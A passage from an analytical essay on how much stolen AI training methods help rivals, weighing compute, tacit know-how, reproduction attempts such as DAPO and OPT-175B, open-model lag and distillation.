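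If a recipe were enough, we might expect a company that owns one to get similar efficiency every time. But the remainder may also reflect deliberate specialisation, fine-tuning for particular tasks and improvements the company made during the period, as well as luck and skill. A direct test requires outsiders to try to reproduce a method, as DAPO did with DeepSeek's reinforcement learning.

### How much compute is a method worth?

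Aschenbrenner based his estimate on an assumed trend in which algorithms improve by about half an order of magnitude a year, or roughly threefold, excluding improvements made after pretraining. At that rate, a tenfold advantage is two years of progress and a hundredfold advantage is four. His figures therefore describe the combined value of all the methods a laboratory discovers over several years, rather than the value of a single secret. They depend on the fourth premise and assume that none of the methods leak or occur to anyone else.

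Mertens and colleagues offer a way to translate such multiples into capability. In their data, ten times more compute raised the log-odds of a correct answer by 0.79. A model that scored 50% would therefore score about 69% with a method worth ten times the compute, and about 83% with one worth a hundred times. Those gains are large, but Mertens and colleagues found that proprietary methods contributed only modestly to the best models. Compute explained 77% of the top model's performance in the first period and 88% in the last. Improvements shared across the field were worth a 7.5-fold increase in compute over the whole period, while the compute behind the top models rose by a factor of nearly 5,000.

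This result is weaker evidence against the third premise than it first appears. A tenfold saving is small beside a 5,000-fold increase in compute, but it could decide which of two rivals with similar clusters is ahead. The paper's "secret sauce" also includes more than recipes, such as high-quality datasets, good engineering and the use of larger models as teachers. It mattered most for small models, where some developers were up to 61 times more efficient than others. DeepSeek, which has a reputation for efficiency, came out only 2.3 times more efficient than small developers.

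The value of a method also depends on how much compute its user has. Gundlach and colleagues describe the gain from a new method as a function of compute, f(C). Training with the new method on C/f(C) of compute matches the old method on C. If the reducible part of a model's error falls as C^−α with the old method and C^−β with the new one, then f(C) grows in proportion to C^(1 − α/β). If α is 0.08 and β is 0.10, for example, the exponent is 0.2, and a laboratory with 1,000 times more compute gets about four times the gain from the same method. If α and β are equal, the exponent is zero and the gain is the same at every level of compute.

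The exponents differed clearly between the LSTM and the transformer, which is why that change dominates when Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate to the budgets of 2023, about 1.3 × 10²² FLOP:

| Change | Estimated saving at 2023 budgets |
|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 352-fold |
| Chinchilla rule | 3.7-fold |
| Improvements that do not depend on scale | 2.6-fold |
| All together | about 3,360-fold |

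At 10¹⁶ FLOP, which one modern graphics card can perform in minutes, they think the total gain could be only about 20-fold, less than hardware improved over a decade. Any serious thief has far more compute than this, so the comparison shows the two ends of a range rather than two realistic rivals. A small error in the measured exponent for the LSTM would also change the estimates considerably.

The two largest items in the table were published years ago, so everyone already has them. Gundlach and colleagues point out that measured progress depends on the baseline. A series of ever larger transformers with mixture-of-experts routing (which sends each piece of text through only part of the network) appears to improve by 63% a year when compared with an LSTM, but shows a constant twofold advantage and no yearly progress when compared with an ordinary transformer. Similarly, a thief gains only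 the difference between the stolen method and the one already in use.

Some methods do help people with few chips. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) classifies several improvements as independent of compute, including layer normalisation, which keeps training stable, and FlashAttention, a faster way of calculating attention. It argues that more such discoveries could produce progress even under hardware controls. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that counting operations understates the benefit of methods such as FlashAttention, which saves time and energy without reducing the number of operations.

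Newer methods may produce larger gains. Gundlach and colleagues' analysis stops at 2023, before reasoning models. They cite an estimate by Ho and Berg that the shift to reasoning was equivalent to ten times more pretraining compute, although reasoning models cost more to run. If the estimate is right, methods like GRPO fit Aschenbrenner's description better than most earlier refinements do.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that a thief also needs compute, data and engineers, and this holds even in the most alarming scenario, *AI 2027*. In it, Russian spies routinely steal American algorithmic secrets but get little use from them because Russia has no major AI project. The leading Chinese company steals both methods and a model but still progresses at half the American pace, mainly for lack of compute. These are assumptions about a fictional future, but they show that people who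 worry about theft do not think a recipe is sufficient.

More thieves may become able to use a stolen recipe. *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that if efficiency keeps improving, developers will eventually be able to train dangerous models on small clusters that nobody monitors. How soon that happens depends partly on how much of future progress works at small scale.

### Would a rival soon find it anyway?

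Aschenbrenner based the fourth premise on a change in publishing. Laboratories had published almost everything until a couple of years before he wrote, and he thought this explained why open models were fairly good. The leading laboratories had since stopped publishing their advances, and academic researchers were contributing little, so he expected methods to diverge between companies and between countries.

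Rivals are likely to find the same improvements independently, because laboratories start from the same published research, run into the same obstacles and can try the same obvious solutions. When a method's benefit does not depend on scale, a small experiment shows most of what a large one would, so many teams are able to search for such methods.

Reinforcement learning for reasoning is the best recent case. In June 2024, Aschenbrenner named reinforcement learning and synthetic data among the breakthroughs that the United States could still deny to China. DeepSeek had published GRPO four months earlier. OpenAI announced its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024 but did not explain its training in detail. In January 2025, DeepSeek released R1 with a paper describing its method. Another Chinese company, Moonshot AI, described a similar approach the same week. Mark Chen, a head of research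 at OpenAI, said publicly that DeepSeek had independently found some of the core ideas behind o1.

The release of o1 did help DeepSeek and Moonshot somewhat by showing that the approach worked, much as the American bomb showed Soviet scientists that a bomb was possible. Tighter security would not have removed this advantage, because no laboratory can sell a reasoning model and also conceal that reasoning models work.

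Other simple ideas have taken longer. Kaplan's scaling rule was published in January 2020, but the Chinchilla correction did not appear until March 2022, although several well-funded laboratories were training large models and had reason to look for the error. Some of them may have found it and not published it. Even so, the correction is the best evidence in AI that a short and valuable secret could last for a year or more.

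A lack of chips can also delay discovery. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, points out that researchers need compute to develop and test new methods, in some cases a great deal. For example, testing a better way of spreading work across many chips may not require a full training run, but it does require many chips. Gundlach and colleagues add that a method whose benefit grows with scale may look unimpressive or even harmful in a small experiment. A laboratory with little compute could therefore try the right idea and discard it. If it learned from a leak which idea works at scale, it would not need the experiments that it lacks the compute to run.

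The fourth premise is therefore a matter of time, and the third depends on it. Suppose a rival spends $1 billion a year on training and steals a method that halves the compute it needs. The method is worth $500 million a year for as long as the rival would otherwise have lacked it. If the rival would have found the method in three months, the theft is worth $125 million. If it would have taken two years, the theft is worth $1 billion, provided nothing better replaces the method in the meantime.

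The recipe argument applies best to a rival with enough compute for large training runs but too little to spare for the experiments that lead to new methods. Chinese laboratories under export controls may well be in that position. A laboratory with as many chips as the methods' owner would probably find most of them on its own before long, and one with very few chips could neither find the ones that bring the largest improvements nor make full use of them.

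## What the know-how of a frontier laboratory consists of

A rival with enough chips and a correct description of a training method still has to make the method work. Its engineers must run the method on thousands of processors for weeks, with suitable data and settings, and notice when something goes wrong. People who think that improvements depend on know-how have this kind of work in mind. It includes at least seven things, and a rival would not get them all in the same way:

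| Know-how | Why a short description lacks it | What would carry it away |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping thousands of chips running together | Voluminous: many small faults, each with its own fix | Mostly code |
| Spotting and repairing a failing training run | Partly unwritten, partly hard to articulate | Logs for familiar faults, people for new ones |
| Choosing settings that still hold at larger scale | Unpublished, but written down inside the laboratory | Configuration files and experimental results |
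| Curating data | Voluminous | The finished dataset, or the code that filters it |
| Building training environments | Voluminous | Code and collections of tasks |
| Knowing which ideas failed | Often unwritten | People, or a log of decisions if one exists |
| Judging which experiment to run next | Hard to articulate | People |

These classifications are judgements based mostly on accounts from laboratories that publish their methods. The laboratories that train the most capable models may differ.

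### The OPT-175B logbook

In May 2022 Meta released OPT-175B, a language model with 175 billion parameters built to match OpenAI's GPT-3. Meta announced in *Democratizing access to large-scale language models with OPT-175B* that it would also release the staff's 114-page logbook so that other researchers could build on the work. The model is long out of date, but the case is still useful because the team started from a published description. Zhang, Roller and colleagues wrote in *OPT* (2022) that they had largely followed the design and settings that OpenAI published for GPT-3.

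Unofficial notes in *Has It Trained Yet?* (Teague, 2022) summarise a talk that Susan Zhang, the paper's first author, later gave about the project. Five engineers had about 1,000 chips for three months. They calculated that training would take 33 days without interruption, which left about two months for design and tuning. They spent the first month on roughly ten false starts. According to the course notes *Infrastructure and platforms for training*, some of that early tuning was wasted because of a bug in the code for tensor parallelism, which splits the calculations within a model across several chips. The first attempt at a full run, number 11, also went badly enough that the team abandoned it and started number 12.

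Training of OPT-175B lasted from November 2021 to January 2022. Zhang and colleagues reported that hardware faults forced at least 35 manual restarts and the replacement of more than 100 machines, and estimated that there were over 70 automatic restarts as well. For a manual restart, the staff paused the run, tested the machines, removed the suspect ones and resumed from the last checkpoint, a saved copy of the partly trained model. The reference page *OPT-175B* estimates that training was running for only 52% to 59% of the time, based on the amount of computation the model needed and the speed of the chips. At the logbook's figure of $2,500 an hour for idle machines, the lost time cost between about $1.4 million and $1.8 million.

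The staff had more trouble with divergence, when the model's error rises sharply instead of continuing to fall, than with broken machines, which are fairly easy to recognise. They noticed that divergence coincided with the collapse of a scaling factor that the software uses to stop very small numbers from rounding to zero, and with a surge in the values coming out of the model's final layer. They learned to restart from a checkpoint saved before these signs appeared, with a lower learning rate so that each training step changed the model less. They also lowered a cap on the size of each change from 1.0 to 0.3.

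Other remedies helped less. The staff switched to the simple optimiser SGD, but learning stalled, so they switched back. Resetting the scaling factor rescued the run only sometimes. A newer version of Megatron, the software they used to divide the model among chips, did help.

All this can be put into words, and a reader can learn it from a few paragraphs. Teague recorded that the team had overlooked a number format called bfloat16, and that an audience member said the format the team used instead was known to be unstable. If the format caused much of the trouble, one sentence from an experienced colleague might have saved weeks. This kind of know-how is as easy to leak as a recipe, but the person who leaks it has to know that the other team needs it.

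The logbook is less useful as a guide to a different model. In the talk, Zhang said many of the problems were hard to reproduce at smaller scale, and the team had settled most decisions by debate, without a formal process for experiments. A version with 66 billion parameters was even less stable than the full model, so the difficulties did not simply grow with size. At the same workshop, a researcher from Google described another remedy for sudden rises in error. Her team had linked the rises to particular batches of training text, so it resumed training from a point before the rise and skipped those batches. Someone who had worked on both models would have had two remedies to try and some sense of when to use each.

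Five engineers working from a public description of GPT-3 came close to matching it, after about ten false starts and more than 100 restarts. Their model, OPT-175B, roughly matched GPT-3 on ten of 16 tests when the prompt contained no worked examples, but tended to do worse than GPT-3 when the prompt contained some.

### Keeping chips running and repairing a run

Much of the work of running a cluster is tedious but easy to describe. When the AI company Imbue set up its machines, some clocks were so wrong that security checks failed and the machines could not install software. An engineer who has seen this fault can explain it in a sentence, but there are many such faults, and they occur more often in larger clusters. If each machine fails once in 1,000 days on average, a job on ten machines runs for about 100 days between failures, and a job on 1,000 machines runs for about one day. *Revisiting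 Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (2025), a study of two clusters at Meta, found that large jobs were the most vulnerable to failures. Engineers can build many of the fixes into software that detects a fault and restarts the job. A thief could copy that software, though some of it would suit only the cluster it was written for.

Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025) is the fullest recent account of a training run. It describes how the company, which builds and distributes open AI models, trained the three-billion-parameter model SmolLM3 on 384 chips for nearly a month. Within hours of the launch, training slowed sharply because the shared storage system had run out of room and was removing parts of the dataset that the run still needed. The staff copied the data onto every machine and kept a spare machine ready with its own copy.

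Training kept slowing down, and the staff could reproduce the fault on any single machine, so broken hardware could not be the cause. The program that fed text to the model was building an index that grew with the planned length of the run, and the effect had been too small to notice in the team's short tests. They replaced the program, but the model's error became noisier. Remembering a similar bug from a few years earlier helped them quickly find the cause: the new program was reading long documents in order, so one poor file could fill a whole batch.

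About two days later, after one trillion tokens of text, the staff noticed that SmolLM3 was doing worse on tests than its smaller predecessor had at the same stage, although its error on the training text looked normal. They traced the problem to the model's starting values, which software sets at random. Each copy of the model was split between two chips, and both chips used the same random seed, so the starting values in the two halves were correlated. The fix took a few lines of code, but the team had to restart training from the beginning.

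Anyone could have copied those few lines, but the team first had to find out that it needed them. It could compare the new model with saved checkpoints of the earlier one, and it had already tested nearly every other change, which left one likely cause. It found and fixed the bug within a day of seeing the gap. A team without those records might have trained for the full month and, by Hugging Face's estimate, ended up with a model no better than the old one at almost twice the cost. A thief could also take such records, since they are files.

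The OPT team had also lost runs to a fault in its tensor-parallelism code, and its logbook had been public for about three years when Hugging Face ran into this one. The two faults may have had little in common, but the published warning didn't keep a team that had trained several models from making a similar mistake.

### Settings and data

Developers of large models cannot try every combination of settings, and the best settings for a small model may not suit a large one. Hugging Face advises teams to start from a design that someone else has already proved. Moonshot AI based Kimi K2 on the design of DeepSeek v3, and Alibaba's Qwen team based its first models on Meta's Llama. Such a design takes thousands of experiments to develop, but the result fits in a configuration file that an engineer can read in minutes. Hugging Face lists the main settings of eight models from five developers in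 one table. A laboratory that publishes none of its settings still has to store them in files to train its models.

Data is harder to reuse. Hugging Face says data curation is by far the most influential part of training, after the speed at which a team can repeat its experiments. Earlier research recommended making 25% of the training text code, even to improve skills other than programming, but when Hugging Face tried this, its model did worse on several English tests. With 10% code, the model did no better or worse on those tests than with none, and the team kept the code because it wanted the model to write programs. Automated methods for choosing the proportions of each kind of text did no better than careful manual experiments. A stolen list of proportions would therefore be most useful to someone with similar data, models and aims.

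A thief who copies the finished dataset can avoid most of this work. SmolLM3 is a small model, but its dataset took up about 24 terabytes, 12 times Dean's estimate for the weights of a leading model. Hugging Face could download it to a new machine in three hours. At one gigabit a second, an ordinary speed for an office connection, the download would take a little over two days. A dataset's size therefore helps defenders detect theft, if they watch for large transfers, more than it helps them prevent it.

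### Building training environments

Reinforcement learning needs an environment, which consists of tasks for the model to attempt and a program that grades its attempts. Both are files that someone could copy. But a model learns only from tasks it gets right some of the time, so a thief with a weaker model would have to select different tasks from the stolen collection.

Marking programs also make errors that are hard to notice. Hugging Face tells developers to read samples of a model's answers before they trust a test score, because the program that extracts the final answer may misread it. In training, the same mistake would penalise correct answers. Developers can address this by checking the program's output, which takes a lot of time but little rare skill.

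It is less obvious how a developer should decide which tasks are worth building. Amodei said on the Cheeky Pint podcast that many models seem good at coding without being good in the ways that matter to users, and that a company without direct contact with users may not know where its model needs to improve. Some of this knowledge accumulates in records of how customers use a product. A rival could steal the records, but they would go out of date, while the owner could keep collecting new ones from its customers.

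### Failed ideas and the next experiment

Researchers also know what did not work. *AI and Trade Secret Protection*, by the consulting firm Ankura, argues that a company that hires a rival's senior engineer may gain most from learning which approaches the rival abandoned and why. Ankura says this knowledge is usually not written down. This is an informed opinion, but Ankura gives no specific case and has a commercial interest in the claim because it sells investigations of departing employees.

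Suppose a laboratory has ten plausible ideas, of which one works, and each costs $1 million to test. A rival that tests them in random order will run 5.5 tests on average before it finds the one that works. If someone tells the rival which idea works, it can run one test and save $4.5 million on average. A list of the nine failures is worth the same, because the rival can infer that the remaining idea works. A laboratory that protects its successes but lets staff talk freely about failures could therefore reveal its successes too.

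A rival who has the successful method can copy it without the list of failures. The list becomes useful when the rival wants to improve on the method and would otherwise repeat the same failures. But it can mislead if it leaves out the conditions of each failure. The OPT team's failed switch to SGD looked like evidence against SGD, although the settings may have been at fault. Ankura recommends that companies keep a log of failures so that they can claim its contents as a trade secret, but the log would also put knowledge scattered among many people into one document that could be stolen.

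Choosing the next experiment is the hardest of these skills to write down. Hugging Face ran more than 100 ablations, small experiments that each change one thing, while developing SmolLM3. The ablations and debugging together used 161,280 chip-hours, 58% as many as the main run. Better choices could have saved some of those hours. Hugging Face advises readers to ask, before testing a change, whether it serves the intended use and whether it makes training better. It also says that anything harmful at small scale can safely be discarded.

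The rule sounds sensible for a three-month project on a small model, but a frontier laboratory that followed it could throw away methods that pay off only at large scale. Its researchers need to judge when to break the rule. Hugging Face describes training as a "learning-by-doing discipline" in which teams that train a model every quarter improve much faster than those that train one a year. That fits the idea that judgement comes with practice, although teams that train more often usually have more chips as well.

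### How much have open laboratories written down?

Published reports leave out much of this. Lewis Tunstall, who leads post-training work at Hugging Face, wrote in the abstract of a lecture, *The Secrets to Training World-Class LLMs*, that most of the decisions that mattered never reach the final paper. Hugging Face tried to correct that with its playbook, which covers the failures as well as the final recipe and comes with code and configuration files. The playbook warns that it is too long to read in one sitting, and it refers readers to separate guides for datasets, large clusters and testing.

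Some of this know-how is now taught. In August 2026, Argonne National Laboratory (2026), a US government research centre, ran a course for people who knew supercomputers but might be new to training language models. It covered lessons from training runs on the laboratory's own machines, including how to choose the number of examples in each training step and how to restart automatically after a fault. The OPT team had to work out some of these things for itself less than five years earlier.

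A large share of the know-how is now built into software too. Megatron-LM, the public program for training across many chips, now has about 269,000 lines of code, according to Hugging Face. Any team can download it and benefit from other people's debugging. Hugging Face estimates that two or three people with enough compute could now pretrain a model like Llama 3. The people who made that estimate have trained many models, and they probably had similarly experienced people in mind.

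Unlike most developers, the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit research institute, publishes its training data and code along with its models. *Olmo 3* (2025), its report on a recent generation, says that its largest reasoning model, with 32 billion parameters, came close to Alibaba's Qwen 3 model of the same size after training on about a sixth as many tokens. So a team that works in the open can get near the best freely available models of that size, apparently without Alibaba's private know-how. But Ai2's researchers had built earlier generations themselves, so their success doesn't show how a new team would do with only the documents.

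Both SmolLM3 and Olmo 3 are also far smaller than frontier models. Open laboratories are least likely to have encountered, and therefore documented, faults that appear only on much larger clusters. Closed laboratories may have documented this know-how well in manuals that outsiders never see.

### What the hiring market can tell us

In 2025 Meta tried to recruit researchers from its rivals for a new group, the Meta Superintelligence Lab. John Collison, who interviewed Amodei for Cheeky Pint, mentioned pay packages of $100 million. Amodei replied that many of Anthropic's staff had turned Meta down, and that Anthropic had lost fewer people than other companies even after allowing for its size. He said keeping staff was one of the most important ways to protect a lead. He gave no retention figures, and he had an obvious interest in making Anthropic's retention look good.

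Such offers suggest that people have something valuable that Meta could not get from public documents. Meta already had chips, experienced engineers and its own published logbook. The recruits may have had practical skill that Meta's engineers lacked. They may also have known recipes that their employers had never disclosed. Those recipes could have been in the employers' files too, so the offers are weak evidence of how useful stolen documents would be.

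Meta might also have been paying for general talent, for famous names that attract other recruits, or to weaken a competitor. High pay doesn't require rare knowledge either, since pay can rise just because compute budgets do. A researcher whose judgement saves 10% of compute spending is worth $100 million a year to a laboratory that spends $1 billion a year on compute, but only $1 million to one that spends $10 million.

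Large offers to individuals do not fit easily with Amodei's view that the most defensible know-how is collective. If a group holds the know-how together, one recruit should bring only a fragment of it, and a buyer would need to hire enough of the team to rebuild it. A buyer who wanted only a recipe could hire one person who knew it, and would have little reason to pay for years of work after the recipe had lost its value. The contract terms and who moved with whom would therefore be better evidence of what buyers wanted than the size of the packages.

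The quality of the models a company builds after such hiring is also ambiguous evidence of what the recruits brought. A strong model might result more from additional chips or better data than from the new staff. Recruits with valuable know-how might still produce a weak model at first, because they may need time to rebuild the code and records they left behind, as the British scientists did after returning from Los Alamos.

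## What attempts to reproduce AI methods have shown

A laboratory that cannot hire a rival's researchers can still try to work out the rival's methods from what the rival has shown or published. Well-equipped teams have caught up quickly after little more than a demonstration. Many fully published methods, however, have worked less well for other people than for their inventors. We would expect neither result if improvements were recipes, because teams with a full paper would then succeed easily and teams with only a demonstration would struggle.

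### Copying from a demonstration

OpenAI released a preview of o1 on 12 September 2024, and DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, 130 days later. In its announcement, OpenAI said that it had used large-scale reinforcement learning to teach the model to reason before answering, and that results improved with more of this training and with more time to think about each question. OpenAI did not publish the algorithm, the training tasks or the size of the model. It showed users only a summary of the model's reasoning, partly to protect its competitive advantage. Competitors therefore knew which general approach to try and that using more compute would improve results, but they had to work out the rest.

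*DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang et al., 2025) describes a simple method. DeepSeek took V3, a model it had already pretrained, and gave it problems with answers that a program could check, mainly in maths, coding and logic. It rewarded correct answers in the right format and did not show the model how to reason. On AIME 2024, an American maths competition for strong school students, the first version's score rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese, so DeepSeek added several more stages of training to produce R1.

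The 130 days between the releases of o1-preview and DeepSeek-R1 do not show how long a newcomer would have needed, because DeepSeek already had much of what it used to build R1. It had published GRPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm used to train R1, seven months before o1-preview appeared, and it had a strong pretrained model, V3, by December 2024.

DeepSeek may also have learned from OpenAI's models. Guo and colleagues acknowledged that some web pages in V3's training data contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, so V3 could have learned from them indirectly. They said DeepSeek had not deliberately included such text in the last phase of pretraining. OpenAI makes the more serious allegation that DeepSeek built R1 partly by training on ChatGPT's outputs.

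According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), DeepSeek was one of several laboratories that released reasoning models within months of o1, some trained with several times less compute. Epoch puts R1's training at 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP and guesses that o1 took ten times as much. It also cites AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, which a small academic team came fairly close to reproducing within seven months, although little information was public.

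Epoch AI compares such cases to the four-minute mile because once one laboratory has succeeded, others know the effort is worthwhile. Soviet bomb scientists benefited in the same way. But successes are more likely to be reported, since a laboratory that spent a year failing to reproduce o1 would have had little reason to announce it.

### Copying from an incomplete recipe

DeepSeek's paper gave other teams much more information than OpenAI's announcement had given DeepSeek. *DAPO* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes an attempt to use DeepSeek's paper by a team from the Chinese company ByteDance and Tsinghua University. The team started from Qwen2.5-32B, an open model from Alibaba that DeepSeek had used in one of its own experiments, so a comparison of their results mostly reflects how well each team ran the reinforcement learning.

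DeepSeek had reached 47% on AIME 2024 with this model. The ByteDance team got only 30% with plain GRPO. After four changes, one of them in two parts, it reached 50% with half as many training steps as DeepSeek:

| Version | AIME 2024 score |
|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | 30% |
| + ignore answers that hit the length limit | 36% |
| + let unlikely words become more likely faster | 38% |
| + penalise very long answers gradually | 41% |
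| + give every token equal weight | 42% |
| + replace questions that teach nothing | 50% |

The team added the changes one after another, so the gain from each may depend on its place in the order. The competition has only 30 questions, so the final lead over DeepSeek amounts to about one question, and the gap between 30% and 47% to about five. The team averaged scores over 32 attempts at the whole set, so luck is unlikely to explain the larger gap.

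Two rows of the table concern answer length. The program cut off any answer that reached the limit and penalized it even if the reasoning had been sound, which gave the model a confusing signal. The team first left the cut-off answers out of training. It then added a penalty that starts at 16,384 tokens and grows steadily to a full point at 20,480, so an answer of 18,432 tokens loses half a point.

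The change to unlikely words loosens GRPO's limit on how far one round of training can move the model. With the usual limit of 20%, a round can raise a token's probability from 1% to only about 1.2%, but from 90% to 100%. Training therefore reinforced likely tokens faster than unlikely ones, and the model's answers to some questions became nearly identical. The team raised the limit on increases to 28% but left the limit on decreases at 20%, because loosening that one would have driven the probability of unlikely tokens to zero.

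Plain GRPO also averages the loss over the tokens in each answer before averaging across answers, so a token in a 10,000-token answer counts one hundredth as much as a token in a 100-token answer. As a result, the model learned too little from good long reasoning and was penalized too little for long stretches of gibberish. Giving every token the same weight added only one point to the score but made training more stable.

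The last change removed questions that the model answered correctly on every attempt or on none, because it learned nothing from them. As the model improved, it got more questions right every time, which left less to learn from in each batch. The team discarded these questions and kept sampling until every batch contained only questions with mixed results. This required generating more answers, but the model reached the same score sooner.

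The team also made two smaller adjustments. It dropped GRPO's penalty for drifting from a reference model, and it had a language model rewrite questions so that every answer was a whole number. One question originally had the answer 11 − 2√6. In the new version, the answer was the sum of the three whole numbers in that expression, 19, which a marking program is much less likely to misread.

Anyone can now copy these changes, since each takes a few lines to describe and the team published its code and data. The hard part was diagnosing the faults. Yu and colleagues recommend watching the length of the answers and how varied the model's choices are, because the reward during training was often a poor guide to performance on new questions. They also warn that small differences in data or settings can cause large differences in results. Other groups had run into similar trouble, and Yu and colleagues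 suspected that DeepSeek's paper had omitted critical details.

DeepSeek knew at least one of them, the larger limit on probability changes. In a later, expanded version of the paper, Guo and colleagues describe this limit as crucial and credit Zhibin Gou with proposing a large one. DeepSeek set it at 10 for R1's first stage of reinforcement learning, while the usual value is 0.2. At 10, a token with a 1% chance could rise to 11% in one round, and the limit on decreases has no effect. The number was in a settings file, so a thief with the file would have had it. But the ByteDance team got its result with a limit of 0.28, and a team that copied DeepSeek's number might have found that it worked badly for a different model.

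The dates are enough for a rough version of the reproduction test. DeepSeek took at most 130 days after seeing o1 to develop R1, without a written record of OpenAI's method. The ByteDance team published 56 days after R1 appeared. If a practised team could have repeated the work in two weeks, then S = (130 − 56)/(130 − 14), or about 0.64, which means DeepSeek's paper replaced nearly two-thirds of the learning.

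This is only an illustration, because the two weeks are a guess and the ByteDance team trained a much smaller model than R1. DeepSeek would have needed more than 130 days without its earlier work on GRPO, so the paper would have saved a less prepared team more time. The ByteDance team may also have started work on reasoning before R1 came out, in which case the paper saved it less time.

### Copying from a full paper

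In 2021, Sharan Narang and colleagues at Google tested a large number of published changes to the transformer in a single codebase. In *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, they reported that most of the changes brought no meaningful improvement. Most of the changes that did help were either minor or developed in the same codebase. The researchers suggested that the gains depended heavily on implementation details.

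When methods give disappointing results in reproduction, the inventors may have had know-how that their papers left out, or the methods may never have worked well outside the original experiments. The test cannot distinguish between these explanations because both would produce the same result.

For optimisers, much of the problem was that new methods were compared with poorly tuned standard ones. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (2025), Kaiyue Wen and colleagues compared newer optimisers with a standard one after carefully tuning the settings of each. The new methods gained less than their inventors had claimed, and the advantage shrank as the models grew. For example, if a new optimiser reaches a target in 60 hours and the standard one takes 100 with poor settings, the new one appears to be 1.67 times as fast. If better settings bring the standard optimiser down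 to 70 hours, the speed-up is only 1.17 times.

Guo and colleagues at DeepSeek found the same effect when they compared GRPO with PPO, the older method. PPO did considerably worse than GRPO on a set of maths problems with one setting at its default of 0.95, but came close when they raised that setting to 1.0. GRPO still had the advantage of needing less tuning and no second network.

These results weaken the case for treating every new method as a valuable secret, since most of the methods a thief stole might add little. But the methods tested came from published research, where researchers have reason to make their own methods look good. The methods a laboratory chooses for its next large training run have passed a stricter test, because the laboratory is about to spend its own money on them. Its internal list of those methods could be worth more to a rival than a collection of published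 papers, even if every method on the list were already public.

A lack of compute can also hold up a team that has a good paper. In *Understanding the diffusion of large language models* (2022), Ben Cottier concluded that the main obstacle for teams following GPT-3 was access to compute, followed by engineering expertise. Meta's OPT-175B fits this finding. It came out two years after OpenAI's GPT-3 paper, but its five engineers had their chips for only three months. Nobody at Meta was struggling with this reproduction for most of the two years, so treating the whole delay as a measure of missing know-how would greatly overestimate how much was missing.

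### How far behind are the followers?

In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that since January the best open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months. Its previous estimate, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months. Many leading open models come from Chinese companies, so people often treat this lag as a sign of how quickly American methods reach China.

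The estimate uses Epoch's Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. For each day, Epoch took the best open model available and found the most recent date on which the leading model was not significantly better. To allow for uncertainty, Epoch recalculated the scores many times from random samples of the benchmark results, and counted the open model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the recalculations. This test is lenient toward open models. When Epoch instead required the open model's central estimate to be higher, the lag grew to six months.

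Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 on its release in April 2026, compared with 150.0 for OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, and 153.5 for Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released in November 2025. On central estimates, Kimi K2.6 still trailed a five-month-old model, but the scores are close and the uncertainty around each is several points wide.

Epoch AI gives two reasons why the true lag may be longer. Open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, possibly because their developers work harder to raise scores on the public ones. Closed laboratories also keep some of their most capable models to themselves, and a model without enough public scores doesn't enter the index.

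Matching a leading model's benchmark scores is also easier than matching its usefulness. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, claim that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work, despite the attention it got. They think the open models of summer 2026 are different, and that GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agentic tasks behind the rapid growth of Anthropic's revenue. If they are right, open developers took considerably longer to match the leaders' usefulness than to match their benchmark scores. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, expects open models to stay close behind mainly in coding, where models can learn from a lot of public code and a program can check the results. In other areas, he expects them to be perpetually catching up.

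### Why a short lag does not settle the question

Even an exact figure for the lag would not tell us whether secrecy works, because followers can catch up in several ways:

| How the follower caught up | What tighter secrecy about methods would have done |
|---|---|
| The leader published the method | Delayed the follower, if the leader had kept quiet |
| The follower hired the leader's staff | Helped only if those staff had known less |
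| The follower trained on the leader's outputs | Very little |
| The follower stole the method | Delayed the follower, perhaps by a lot |
| The follower found the method itself | Nothing |

Most laboratories probably do several of these at once. Something is also clearly compensating for the open models' lack of compute. Epoch AI lists Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, from January 2026, at 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP and GPT-5 at 6.6 × 10²⁵, although it calls the second figure speculative. Kimi K2.5 scored within two points of GPT-5 less than six months later, on about an eleventh of the compute. We would expect this if Moonshot had better algorithms than OpenAI had used for GPT-5, but also if it had copied OpenAI's methods or trained on the outputs of other companies' models.

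Hiring may favour the leading laboratories more than the followers. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI and Anthropic pay early-career researchers about twice as much as DeepSeek does, after adjusting for the cost of living. Some researchers have moved from OpenAI to smaller companies such as Mistral AI, but others have moved the opposite way. Leading laboratories can also read DeepSeek's papers, while OpenAI does not publish equivalent papers.

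Theft is the hardest route to measure, because outsiders can mistake it for independent discovery. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted security experts, who rated spying through people, and other weaknesses in staff and procedures, as highly feasible for attackers at every level of ability. An employee may give away a method in a conference talk or over dinner without realising it. The listener may then reach the result sooner without either laboratory knowing why.

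### Distillation and the accusations of 2026

Distillation lets a follower benefit from a training method without learning what it is. The follower sends many questions to the stronger model, called the teacher, and collects its answers, preferably with the reasoning written out. It discards the answers that are wrong or badly written, then trains its own model, the student, to produce the rest. The student learns to imitate the results of the teacher's training.

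For producing a good small reasoning model, training on a stronger model's answers can work better than copying its training method. Qwen2.5-32B scored 30% on AIME 2024 after training with plain GRPO, 47% with DeepSeek's reinforcement learning, and 50% with the ByteDance team's improved version of GRPO. When DeepSeek instead trained a Qwen2.5 model of the same size on R1's answers, the model scored 72.6%, not far below R1's 79.8%.

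The benefit falls as the student gets smaller, and how fast it falls depends on the test. Figures that Epoch AI collected for R1 and its students show this:

| Model | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 (the teacher) | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| 32 billion parameters | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| 7 billion parameters | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
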